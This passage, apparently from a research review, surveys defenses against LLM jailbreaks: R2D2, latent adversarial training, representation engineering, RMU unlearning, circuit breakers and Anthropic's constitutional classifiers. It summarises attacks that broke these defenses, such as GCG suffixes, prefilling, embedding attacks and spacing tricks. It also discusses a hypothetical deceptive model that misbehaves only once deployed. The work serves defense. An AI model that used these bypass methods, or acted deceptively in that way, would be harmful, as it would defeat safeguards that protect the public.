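where p is the probability that the model gives the harmful target text in response to the attack, r is the probability that it gives a standard refusal, and L_chat is the ordinary loss on harmless conversations. The first term pushes the model away from the harmful text. It is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and only about 0.1 when p is 0.1. The second term pulls the model toward refusing, and the third is there to preserve its usefulness.

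R2D2's full training run took 500 steps and 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. Building eight attacks from scratch at every step would have required 4,000 attacks, which alone would have taken more than 1,300 processor-hours.

The method worked very well against GCG. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time on their model, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat, the strongest open competitor of the same size. R2D2 also improved resistance to every other attack they tried, but by less when the attack was unlike GCG. In tests from the later circuit-breaker paper by Zou and colleagues, GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time against the R2D2 model, while two other attacks, PAIR and TAP-T, succeeded 59.9% and 68.7% of the time. Both use a language model to write and revise requests in ordinary prose, whereas GCG produces strings of gibberish.

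The inner search in R2D2 therefore finds new attacks, but only of one kind. Without a set of allowed changes like the one for images, the search method in practice determines what the model learns to resist. Mazeika and colleagues suggest training against several different attacks at once. That would probably help, but somebody would first have to invent each kind of attack, so the process would still be attack-and-patch with a faster inner loop. They similarly present R2D2 as a demonstration of how attacks and defenses can develop together, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends HarmBench for "iterative safety training" for the same reason.

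R2D2 may also have made the model a worse assistant. The circuit-breaker paper reports that the R2D2 model scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability, compared with 7.60 for a Mistral model with ordinary refusal training. R2D2's share of this gap is uncertain. Mazeika and colleagues report a score of 6.5 for their Mistral comparison model, and they built the R2D2 version from Mistral's base model with a different set of instructions, which could itself affect the score.

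### Attacking the model's internal states

Latent adversarial training avoids the slow search through text by attacking the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Call the earlier layers f and the later layers g, so that the model's output for an input x is g(f(x)). Ordinary adversarial training changes x. Latent adversarial training changes the activations f(x) instead, and looks for the change δ that produces

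max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

As in ordinary adversarial training, the perturbation δ has a maximum size. Activations vary continuously, so the program can search for δ with the same gradient method that Mądry and colleagues used on images.

Casper and colleagues argue that many different inputs may lead to harmful behavior through similar internal states. Disturbing a model's activations directly might therefore trigger the behavior without anyone having to find an input that does so, and the model can then learn to resist it. They do not expect a real attacker to alter activations. Some of the disturbed states will not correspond to any possible input, so the training covers more than it needs to.

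Perturbing a model's activations restores the set of allowed changes that adversarial training for text had lost, but not the justification for that set. Nobody can say what an activation change of a given size means, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the size. They also found the method sensitive to which layer they perturbed.

Casper and colleagues got their strongest results on images. They tested networks on 18 kinds of attack absent from training and measured the balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy. By that measure, latent training brought a 68% larger improvement than ordinary adversarial training. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text, the advantage was only about 1%. With Llama 2 7B, latent training usually matched or beat ordinary adversarial training at removing undesirable text. Results were mixed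 for trojans, which are hidden triggers planted during training, and some runs made them harder to remove. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) credits this work with significantly better robustness to novel attacks. That is a generous summary of the language results, which included no tests of jailbreaks.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) did so four months later in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, and they changed the attacker's goal. Their targeted version pushes the model toward a particular harmful answer, rather than away from a good answer in any direction. Each training example paired a harmful request with a harmful answer and a refusal. The attacker disturbed four layers of the model at once to make the harmful answer more likely, and the researchers trained the model to refuse anyway.

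Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with a related method that disturbs the model's numerical representation of the input words. On Llama 2 7B, the combination matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. On Llama 3 8B, the PAIR attack succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% after refusal training alone. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. Manual testers found the Llama 3 model fairly difficult to jailbreak but still succeeded.

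The untargeted version resisted some attacks about as well as the targeted version and others much worse. Specifying what harmful answers look like therefore helped, even without specifying which jailbreaks to expect. This requires much less advance knowledge than anticipating the attacks, and a developer can do it before any red team starts work.

### What latent adversarial training owes to earlier proposals

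The idea of making the attacker's task easier in this way also appears in conceptual work on AI alignment, where it addresses a different danger. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) considers a model that behaves well throughout training and then does something unacceptable in use. Ordinary adversarial training could prevent this if the attacker found the relevant input, but some inputs are impossible to construct in advance. Hubinger takes an example from Paul Christiano, who mentored the research at OpenAI. A deceptive model might misbehave only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had publicly factored. No attacker could produce those factors during training, but somebody might publish them later.

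Christiano's solution was to let the attacker describe a situation without producing it. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input and quotes two conditions from Christiano that a workable scheme must meet. The attacker must be able to find a pseudo-input that leads to unacceptable behavior, if one exists, and the model must be able to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs without too much difficulty. The second condition rules out descriptions such as "any input that would make the model want to kill everyone", on which no model could behave acceptably. Hubinger's scheme also needs an overseer that can estimate how likely the model is to misbehave in the situation described, and the proposed overseer is a more capable version of the model itself. Hubinger discusses at length whether that could work but reports no experiment.

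A perturbed activation can serve as a pseudo-input. If some internal state represents "the factors of RSA-2048 have appeared", a program might activate it without factoring anything. Latent adversarial training therefore resembles the conceptual proposal, but for the method, Casper and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on image recognition by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, which predates Hubinger's post. They thank Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn in their acknowledgements for "insightful posts on latent adversarial training".

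Most plausibly, the technique came from computer vision and the posts influenced its new purpose. Earlier researchers had disturbed activations mainly to make models resist small changes to images without much computation. Casper and colleagues used the technique against failures that developers had not foreseen, which was also Hubinger's concern. An acknowledgement is not proof that the posts changed what they did. Both sources predate the jailbreaking of ChatGPT, so latent adversarial training did not begin as a repair for jailbreaks, even if jailbreaks later became one of its main tests.

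A project at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, addressed Christiano's concerns more practically. Its researchers trained a classifier to filter out passages in which somebody gets hurt and used adversarial examples to improve it, leaving the text-generating model unchanged. In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP, 2022), Ziegler explains the project through Christiano's division of the alignment problem into judging a system's outputs and avoiding rare catastrophes. Although the motive was conceptual, the researchers worked by collecting attacks and training on them. According to Casper and colleagues, the finished classifier remained somewhat vulnerable even to the kind of attack used in its training.

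### Training models to reason over written policies

In December 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a more recent alternative that starts from written rules to train models that reason step by step before they answer. The developer gives a model its safety policies and has it generate answers whose reasoning refers to them. The developer then fine-tunes the model on these examples with the policies removed from the prompt, so that the model has to recall them by itself. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that comply with the policies, as judged by another model that has access to the policies.

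In principle, this addresses one cause of mismatched generalization. A model trained only on examples of refusals has to infer the rule behind them, while a model that has learned the rule itself can apply it to a request in an unfamiliar form, if it recognizes the request's purpose. Like the harmful answers in targeted latent training, the policies specify what the model should withhold but not how someone might ask for it. Red teams can still influence the result by revealing gaps in the policies and supplying difficult requests for training.

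## Circuit breakers and their roots in research on model representations

Circuit breakers also start from what a model should withhold, but they make a harmful answer turn into nonsense once it has begun, rather than teaching the model to refuse. They have the strongest claim of any jailbreak defense to have started from an idea, because they build on two earlier papers that were mainly about other things.

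### Reading and controlling internal states

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed studying language models from the top down. They took the pattern of activity across many neurons as their basic unit, as one school of neuroscience does, whereas much earlier work had tried to explain neural networks through single neurons and the connections between them. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the approach into two steps, reading and control.

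Reading means finding a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept. To find one for harmfulness, the researchers gave Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. They paired the instructions, subtracted one instruction's activations from the other's in each pair, and took the direction in which these differences varied most. The dot product of this "reading vector" and the activations for a new instruction gives a harmfulness score.

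Control means changing the model's activations. Researchers can add a vector to them, remove one, or train small add-on matrices called low-rank adapters. The training loss for these adapters depends on the activations, not on the text the model writes. Circuit breakers later used the same kind of training.

Most of the paper concerns honesty, emotion, bias and similar topics, but a short part on jailbreaks starts from the suffix attack (GCG) that Zou had published with other colleagues three months earlier. The researchers tested whether jailbreaks work by making a harmful request look harmless to the model, and found that they apparently don't. The reading vector separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy, even when the researchers added a manual jailbreak that worked about half the time or a suffix that nearly always worked. Information about the harm was still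 present inside the model but no longer led to a refusal.

The researchers then amplified that information while the model ran. Refusals of harmful instructions rose from 65% to 84% under the manual jailbreak and from 16% to 83% under the suffix attack. Without an attack, compliance with harmless instructions fell from 94% to 88%. Both attacks already existed, and nobody had adapted them to the defense. Controlling a model's representations can also weaken its safeguards. Adding a vector for happiness to a Llama 2 chat model raised its compliance with harmful instructions from 0% to 100%.

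### From reading vectors to unlearning

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, removed knowledge from a model by controlling its internal representations. They reasoned that if a model no longer knows how to help make a weapon, a jailbreak can't extract that knowledge. Their benchmark contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are based on experts' threat models of how an attack would proceed, so this stage also drew on security engineering.

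The removal method became known as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). In the paper's first version, which used a different name, training minimizes

L = ‖h_new(x_f) − (h_old(x_f) + c·v)‖² + α‖h_new(x_r) − h_old(x_r)‖²

Here x_f is hazardous text, x_r is ordinary text, and h_old and h_new are the activations of the original and altered models. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text in a direction v, and the second keeps those for ordinary text close to their original values. The constant c sets the size of the push, and α sets the weight of the second term.

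At first, the researchers calculated v by telling the model that it was a novice in some field, then that it was an expert, and subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones. By the time the method was called RMU, v was a fixed random direction. This suggests that moving the activations away from their original position mattered more than where they ended up. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for pushing activations without regard to which of their features encode the unwanted knowledge.

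With the first version, the accuracy of Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters, fell from 76.3% to 30.9% on the biology questions, where guessing would score 25%. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. The smaller model that Li and colleagues examined by subject also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. They tried GCG on two questions. GCG jailbroke the original model in under 50 steps, while the altered model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computation. Circuit breakers aim for the same behavior, though two questions are far too few to establish robustness.

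The origins of circuit breakers are better documented than those of most jailbreak defenses. Andy Zou, Long Phan and Dan Hendrycks co-wrote all three papers in this line of research. In the circuit-breaker paper, Zou and colleagues say they expanded RMU into a family of techniques.

### Why the attack should not matter

Zou and colleagues argue that many different inputs can lead a model to the same harmful answer, but that writing the answer requires internal states that represent its content. If those states do not depend on the attack, disrupting them should stop every attack, including ones not yet invented. The developer would then need good coverage of harmful outputs and could ignore the inputs. They add that a model writes an answer in many steps, so an attacker has to keep control throughout and the defense has many chances to interrupt.

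The claim of independence is the argument's weak point. A language model's activations depend on all the text it has read so far, including the attack, so two jailbreaks that elicit the same answer won't produce identical states. The states only have to be similar enough for the training to generalize, and whether they are has to be tested by experiment. One of the paper's examples shows the limits of this similarity. When the researchers supplied the opening of a drug-making answer, Mistral 7B's circuit breaker took effect before the model had written anything itself. When they disguised the drug's name with hyphens, it took effect only after the model had started writing.

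The method also generalizes less well across subjects than across attacks. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3 8B on one category of harm at a time. When the model was trained only on cybercrime, 4.4% of attacks seeking help with cybercrime succeeded, compared with 51.2% of those seeking chemical or biological help. When it was trained only on chemical and biological harms, 1.6% of attacks seeking that kind of help succeeded, compared with 59.0% of those seeking help with cybercrime. Mistral 7B generalized better. A developer therefore still has to list the harms in advance, but this is easier than listing attacks, especially if the main worry is a few kinds of weapon.

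### How representation rerouting works

Representation rerouting needs two sets of text. The researchers used an uncensored language model to write the circuit breaker set, which contains harmful requests and answers. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama 3, which already had strong refusal training, the researchers also added examples of correct refusals.

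Training uses a frozen copy of the original model and a second copy with adapters that can change. At each step, the program takes text from both sets, runs it through both copies and compares their activations at two layers. For harmful text, the loss is

L_s = max(0, (h_old · h_new) / (|h_old| |h_new|))

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of activations, treated as vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

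Two coordinates are enough to show the calculation, though real activations have thousands. Suppose some harmful text produces (3, 4) in the original model and (4, 3) in the altered one. Multiplying matching coordinates and adding gives 12 + 12 = 24. Both arrows have length 5, so we divide by 5 × 5 to get a loss of 24/25 = 0.96, which training will keep reducing. If the altered model produces (4, −3) instead, the arrows are at right angles, the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, and the loss is 0. The opposite direction, (−3, −4), has a cosine of −1, but the max function clips this to 0, so moving the arrows past a right angle doesn't lower the loss further.

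For text in the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two sets of activations:

L_r = |h_old − h_new|

A shift from (3, 4) to (4, 3) now costs about 1.41, and only an unchanged state costs nothing. The program minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, with weights that change during training:

L = α(1 − t/2T) × L_s + α(t/2T) × L_r

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α sets the overall scale. For Llama 3, the researchers used α = 10 and T = 150. The weight on disrupting harmful states falls linearly from about 10 to 5 during training, while the weight on preserving harmless ones rises linearly from about 0 to 5. Early training can therefore disrupt harmful states with little penalty for changing harmless ones, and that penalty grows as training continues.

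The whole process took 20 minutes on one processor, compared with 128 processor-hours for R2D2.

### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested the models on plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, using HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues' collection of harmful requests and attacks. Zou and colleagues also measured how often each model refused ordinary requests from real conversations.

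| Model | Average attack success | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.1% | 8.05 | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 | 6.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 76.7% | 7.60 | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B with R2D2 | 31.7% | 6.00 | 10.6% |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 | 3.4% |

The results were striking in June 2024, particularly because the models lost so little conversational ability. The averages include three attacks that are impossible in an ordinary chat window. In one, called a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer, and in the other two the attacker directly alters the model's internal numbers. Llama 3 did very badly on all three before the change. In the seven tests where the attacker could only supply text, its average fell from 17.8% to 2.4%, still a large improvement.

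The method also worked on a model that accepts images, where it cut the success rate of a gradient-based image attack from 91.0% to 14.3%. In an AI agent forced to begin its response by calling a software tool, it cut compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 14%.

The researchers also tried detecting the harmful states without changing them, by training a linear probe on the same data and stopping the model whenever the probe flagged a word. Over five tests on Llama 3, this cut average attack success from 32.6% to 9.0%, while rerouting cut it to 3.1%. The attacks were not designed to fool the probe, so it might do worse against an attacker who knew about it.

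### How known attacks shaped the method

Attacks motivated the circuit-breaker work, according to its web page. Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson co-wrote both the circuit-breaker paper and the July 2023 paper on the suffix attack. All three worked on circuit breakers at Gray Swan, an AI security company that Kolter and Fredrikson helped found.

Zou and colleagues used attacks from HarmBench to guide their choice of settings, without adapting the attacks to the model under test. They did remove training examples that closely resembled HarmBench's requests, to keep the model from memorizing the test.

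The circuit breaker researchers also compared possible losses by experiment. RMU's loss, which uses a fixed random direction, failed to converge on Llama 3. A version that drew a new random direction at each step did converge, but average attack success was 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss on the same six tests. On Mistral, RMU's loss was more robust than the cosine loss, with attack success of 2.8% compared with 7.0%, but the model's MT-Bench score was 7.1 instead of 7.5. The researchers preferred the cosine loss for its overall balance.

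Another problem was that Llama 3 would refuse the harmful requests in the circuit breaker set, so its activations would represent a refusal and training would disrupt the wrong states. The researchers therefore deleted the requests from some examples and kept only the harmful answers. This lowered average attack success from 5.8% to 2.5%. It also made the training data resemble a prefilling attack, in which the model continues a harmful answer it did not start. Prefilling was one of the supposedly unseen attacks in the evaluation, but it was probably closer to the training data than the others were.

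Adding refusals to the retain set raised the attack success rate slightly, from 0.6% to 2.5%, but improved the model's MT-Bench score from 7.7 to 8.0. Zou and colleagues accepted this tradeoff. In all these choices, the researchers used attacks to measure the defense and choose among versions of an idea they already had.

### Is this training against known attacks?

Zou and colleagues contrast their "attack-agnostic" method with adversarial training, which they say counters specific attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr and colleagues instead discuss circuit breakers under the heading "training against existing attacks", alongside two defenses against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads). They say all three defenses generate adversarial examples and train on them.

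The published algorithm for representation rerouting doesn't match that description, because no step generates or improves an attack. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers without jailbreaks around them, and the closest thing to an attack is that some requests are deleted. R2D2 fits the description much better. Zou and colleagues are right to call the training "attack-agnostic", but the term describes the development process less well, since they used known attacks to help set the scale of the losses and other settings.

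Nasr and colleagues are more convincing when they compare the method with Mądry's. They argue that in computer vision, only training that searches for the worst attack as it runs has brought meaningful robustness, and even then only against the kinds of attack it searches. Representation rerouting reduces the average loss on a fixed collection of harmful text, without searching for the wording or context in which the disruption will fail. Latent adversarial training does search, but it searches activations and may miss what a real attacker would type.

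Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attack that succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried against circuit breakers. This is strong evidence against the original claim that circuit breakers are robust to unseen attacks. It doesn't show whether the method began with an idea or with a list of jailbreaks, since a defense based on a principle can also fail.

### The breaks and the authors' response

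By then circuit breakers had been under attack for more than a year. Peng and colleagues note that the first public break came within hours. In the summer of 2024, Schwinn and Geisler re-examined one of the original tests, in which the attacker directly adjusts the numbers that represent the input words. Zou and colleagues had reported attack success rates of 9.6% on Llama 3 and 15.7% on Mistral. Schwinn and Geisler raised these to 51.7% and 57.2% by using a better search method and starting point. When they also generated 20 responses to each request and counted an attack as successful if any response was harmful, both rates reached 100%.

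The final increase partly reflects a stricter standard for the defense, under which one failure in 20 counts as a break. This is reasonable because real attackers can try again. But the same attack succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, and it cannot be used against a closed model, whose users can send only text. The result therefore shows that the original test was too weak, but not that circuit breakers are useless in a product. Schwinn and Geisler also mention outside testers who got past the defense by hand, in one case by changing the spacing of harmful text. This is more worrying because anybody can do it, and it is consistent with the delay that Zou and colleagues saw when they put hyphens in a drug's name.

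Zou and colleagues do not appear to have published a rebuttal. They had released their code and trained models, which made the re-examination much easier, and Schwinn and Geisler thank them for helping with it. The abstract in the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings still includes the claim that the method works "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". However, Zou and colleagues limit their claims in the paper to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message, so attacks spread over many messages were outside its scope.

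### Were circuit breakers ever deployed?

The only clear case of deployment is Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B that Gray Swan built with circuit breakers and other forms of representation control. In the paper's tests, attacks on Cygnet succeeded 0.8% of the time on average, and it scored slightly higher on MT-Bench than the original Llama 3. When Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, anyone could use Cygnet for free on the company's website or pay to use it through an API (Gray Swan, 2024). The company also offered to install it on customers' own computers.

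Cygnet was a real product, though a small one. Gray Swan called it an "illustration" at its launch and a "demonstration" of the company's approach in *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet*. On the same page, Gray Swan promises to harden the model as the company discovers new attacks, so even this product was to have its own attack-and-patch cycle. In June 2025 the company still listed it as *Cygnet v1.0.0*, with 8 billion parameters. Gray Swan announced no successor in its *Latest News*, which runs to December 2025.

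Among the large developers, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, came closest to publicly committing to circuit breakers. Its draft risk management framework, *RMF Draft* (February 2025), lists them among safeguards that the company "may potentially utilize" and describes them as using representation engineering to interrupt the internal states behind hazardous outputs. The draft does not establish that xAI used them. The company did have a direct link to this research through Jimmy Ba, a co-author of the RMU paper who worked at xAI.

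xAI's later disclosures point to safeguards other than circuit breakers. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) describes its most basic safeguard against misuse as training and instructing its models to decline clearly criminal requests, with stronger safeguards for more dangerous subjects. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) announces a new input filter. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) credits safety training with greatly improving resistance to attacks and reports that the input filter blocks almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge.

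*Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards*, an outside test by LatchBio, concludes that the model's refusals of dangerous biology requests come mainly from the model itself, and that input classifiers play a smaller part than in other systems the company tested. Ordinary safety training is the more likely explanation, though a change to the model's internal states could in principle also explain this. Safety training produces refusals, whereas representation rerouting as published tends to produce gibberish.

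Other leading developers describe their protection in terms of classifiers. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use classifiers against misuse, and that xAI uses loosely described "filters". Anthropic also relies on classifiers for Fable 5. There is no good evidence that any leading developer has put circuit breakers into a major product, but companies disclose little about how they train their models, so one of them could be using circuit breakers without saying so.

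Gray Swan now promotes a different kind of defense. Its *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats* advertises Cygnal, a filter that checks prompts, responses and tool calls. The company says it continuously trains Cygnal on currently successful attacks collected from more than 23,000 red-teamers. According to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*, the company has more than 20 customers, and the data company Snowflake has built Gray Swan's runtime protection into its own platform.

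Gray Swan's marketing thus presents repeated attacking and patching as the main reason to buy, two years after its researchers offered circuit breakers as a way out of the "cat-and-mouse" contest with attackers. Successful attacks on circuit breakers may have contributed to this change, but there is also a commercial reason. Representation rerouting requires access to a model's weights, which a business renting a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't have, whereas a filter can be placed in front of any model.

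## How the first constitutional classifiers were developed

Constitutional classifiers, like Gray Swan's Cygnal, work outside the model. In the first system, which Anthropic published in January 2025, one classifier checks what the user writes, another checks the model's answer as it appears, and either can stop the exchange. Sharma and colleagues explain the finished system at length but discuss its development mostly in footnotes, appendices and a few sentences on related work. These passages show that the team turned to classifiers after trying to patch the model itself.

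### What already existed

Developers used classifiers to moderate content before anyone jailbroke ChatGPT. In 2022 Todor Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described how they trained theirs, partly on synthetic data. According to Sharma and colleagues, that work showed the importance of data quality and of active learning, in which developers label the examples most likely to improve the classifier. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a later classifier, credits it with establishing the now common approach of having a language model judge prompts and responses against a list of risks. In March 2024 Kim and colleagues argued that filtering a model's outputs would stop many of the jailbreaks then in use.

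The written rules came from Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. In that method, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and a model's judgments replace much of the human feedback on harmlessness. Sharma and colleagues say the classifiers are based on a similar process, and several people, including Jared Kaplan, Ethan Perez and Amanda Askell, co-wrote both papers. The main change was that the principles were used to generate training examples for a separate filter instead of to shape the assistant itself.

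Sharma and colleagues take the swiss-cheese model from *Human Error*, a 1990 book by the psychologist James Reason.

By 2024, Anthropic could draw on earlier examples of input and output filters, language models used as classifiers, synthetic training data and written principles. Its contribution was to combine them, using the principles to generate the training data, and to target a particular kind of jailbreak.

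### Early attempts

The team first tried the usual attack-and-patch approach on the model itself, fine-tuning it on successful red-team attacks. In preliminary experiments this did not generalize reliably. For example, a model that had learned to resist an attack in ordinary text might still fail when the same harmful behavior involved code. Sharma and colleagues give no figures for these experiments, but they say explicitly that these limitations led them to explore classifiers.

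The team's first classifiers were ordinary language models prompted with written instructions to judge a conversation. Outside organizations and individuals red-teamed them. The team then switched to fine-tuned classifiers because fine-tuning let it address vulnerabilities systematically and a specialized model could do the job with less computation.

*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a related project, shows more of what can go wrong with these two approaches. The researchers tried to stop models from helping build a bomb, hoping that such a narrow problem would be easier to solve. Sharma, Perez and Jesse Mu worked on both projects. The team fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 to refuse 3,725 attacks from HarmBench. An automated attack that resembled the training examples drew 338 suspicious answers from the original model but only one, a false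 alarm, from the three new versions combined. However, a different attack, which the researchers found by hand, still worked on all three versions, in between one and six of every ten answers they graded.

They also built a prompted classifier from GPT-4o. It read the request and the answer together, as the exchange classifiers in Anthropic's second system later did, and worked through a checklist before deciding. Members of the public made more than 3,000 attempts to get past it and found six workable attacks, which the researchers used to improve the classifier's instructions. The revised classifier was more robust than the other defenses they tested, but one of 321 existing jailbreaks still beat it consistently. Further changes either made it less useful or failed to make it more robust overall.

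Wang and colleagues published this about two months before the constitutional classifiers appeared, so the two projects probably overlapped. It is unclear how much one influenced the other. Both teams found that repairing a defense one attack at a time had limits. Sharma and colleagues write that more fine-tuning would probably have improved the earlier classifier.

### A narrower goal

By August 2024, before it had any results from the system, Anthropic had chosen to target universal jailbreaks because they mattered more than other jailbreaks under its threat model. Attacks that switched off most of a model's safeguards were already circulating. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* made universal jailbreaks the focus of a new initiative, and Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported on August 8 that participants would test the company's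 system for reviewing model outputs.

A defense can let through more than half of individual requests and still block most attempts at a process that requires many of them. Suppose that making a weapon takes ten steps, that an attacker needs the model's help with each, and that each request independently has a 60% chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If the attacker has a universal jailbreak that works on each request 95% of the time, that chance rises to about 60%.

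Sharma and colleagues use a more cautious version that gives the attacker credit for partial answers. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Their hypothetical attacker gets full answers to 60% of questions, like the most successful participant in their first test, and partial answers to the rest. Each step then succeeds with probability

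0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Someone using the protected model completes all ten steps about 7% of the time, compared with 60% for someone using an unprotected model. Over 50 steps, the paper estimates that the safeguards reduce the chance of success by about five orders of magnitude.

These figures depend heavily on the steps being independent. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could recover from some errors by asking more questions. The calculation also applies to a novice who needs help throughout. A trained chemist who lacks one piece of information may need only one answer, and a defense against universal jailbreaks offers much less protection in that case.

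The narrower goal draws heavily on security engineering. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), Sharma cites the common view in security that no system is perfect and says what matters most is how much effort an attack takes. Anthropic has since proposed a framework for grading jailbreaks by severity, because some unlock only minor misbehavior while others unlock a wide range of harmful outputs.

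### From written rules to training data

The team starts by writing two lists in plain language. In the published example, the harmful list covers the main stages of obtaining, making and using chemical weapons, and evading the controls on their ingredients. The harmless list includes ordinary chemistry, such as cooking, medicines and batteries, and unrelated subjects such as gardening. It also includes phishing and counterfeiting money, because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons and has to learn not to flag other crimes, which are left to Claude's own training.

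The harmless list improved security as well as convenience. Sharma and colleagues trained some classifiers without the data generated from the list, though they kept a fixed pool of ordinary text. Including the generated data improved robustness by over 40%, probably because developers have to set a classifier's blocking threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare. A classifier that confuses mustard with mustard gas needs a higher threshold, which lets more attacks through.

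Next, the team uses a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. This model writes questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals.

The team then varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the instructions that accompany them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It can combine several of these changes. For the prototype, it added attacks from automated red-teaming, in which the helpful-only model uses descriptions of known techniques to generate new attacks, some of them long or spread over several messages. Finally, the team adds harmless material from outside contractors to reduce false alarms.

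Past attacks thus enter the data at two points, but the rules determine which content counts as harmful. To cover a new subject, the team can change the lists and generate a new data set without waiting for anyone to jailbreak the model on that subject.

### Two classifiers and a running score

The input classifier is a fine-tuned language model. It receives the user's text inside a template that describes the task and predicts the word that labels the text harmful or harmless. The team also trained it to block attempts to set up a code or otherwise disguise the answer so that nobody could understand it without the request.

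This covers a gap in the output classifier, which receives only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues' 2023 theorem about disguised outputs concerned the same gap, but Sharma and colleagues do not cite it, so it probably did not directly influence this feature.

The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing, because users expect to see an answer as it appears. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer if this estimate crosses a threshold. Training minimizes

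L = λ × L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t)

where the sum runs over every token position t. The label y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and p_t is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. BCE, binary cross-entropy, equals −log(p_t) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so it is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It acts as a regularizer, which discourages the classifier from fitting its examples too narrowly, and λ sets its weight.

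There are two natural ways to calculate p_t. One uses the classifier's raw score at that token, s_t. The other uses the highest score so far, m_t, which reflects the fact that the system cannot resume an answer after stopping it. The team gradually moved from the first to the second:

p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × m_t

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

Suppose the raw scores for four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3. The highest scores so far are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. If the answer is harmful, the BCE terms add up to 5.34 with the raw scores and 4.36 with the highest scores, because the classifier is no longer penalized for lowering its estimate after a correct alarm. If the answer is harmless, the total rises from 2.29 to 3.55, because the false alarm at the third token counts again at the fourth. Using the highest scores matches what the user experiences,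 but only the highest-scoring token passes a training signal back to the model. This can make training unstable, a problem that starting with the raw scores avoids.

In a comparison of the two designs, predicting a label as the next word was more accurate than token-by-token scoring for both classifiers. The team kept token-by-token scoring for outputs because it made streaming simpler, so this part of the system came from a product requirement, not from an attack or a theory of robustness. In 10,000 jailbreak attempts, Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier stopped 117 answers (1.17%) only after they had already revealed harmful information.

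### Corrections along the way

Sharma and colleagues kept changing the classifiers during development. They say their method let them adapt quickly when they noticed vulnerabilities, without collecting data by hand. They advise other developers to update the constitution regularly to address weaknesses found in testing. They also found they could reduce false alarms by adding harmless categories that an earlier version had blocked too often to the constitution, then retraining.

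This is an attack-and-patch cycle, but a patch can be a new rule. The data generator turns that rule into many examples in different languages and styles, so the patch can cover more than the attack that prompted it. Sharma and colleagues don't list the vulnerabilities or give the number of rounds, so readers can't tell how much of the final constitution came from such corrections.

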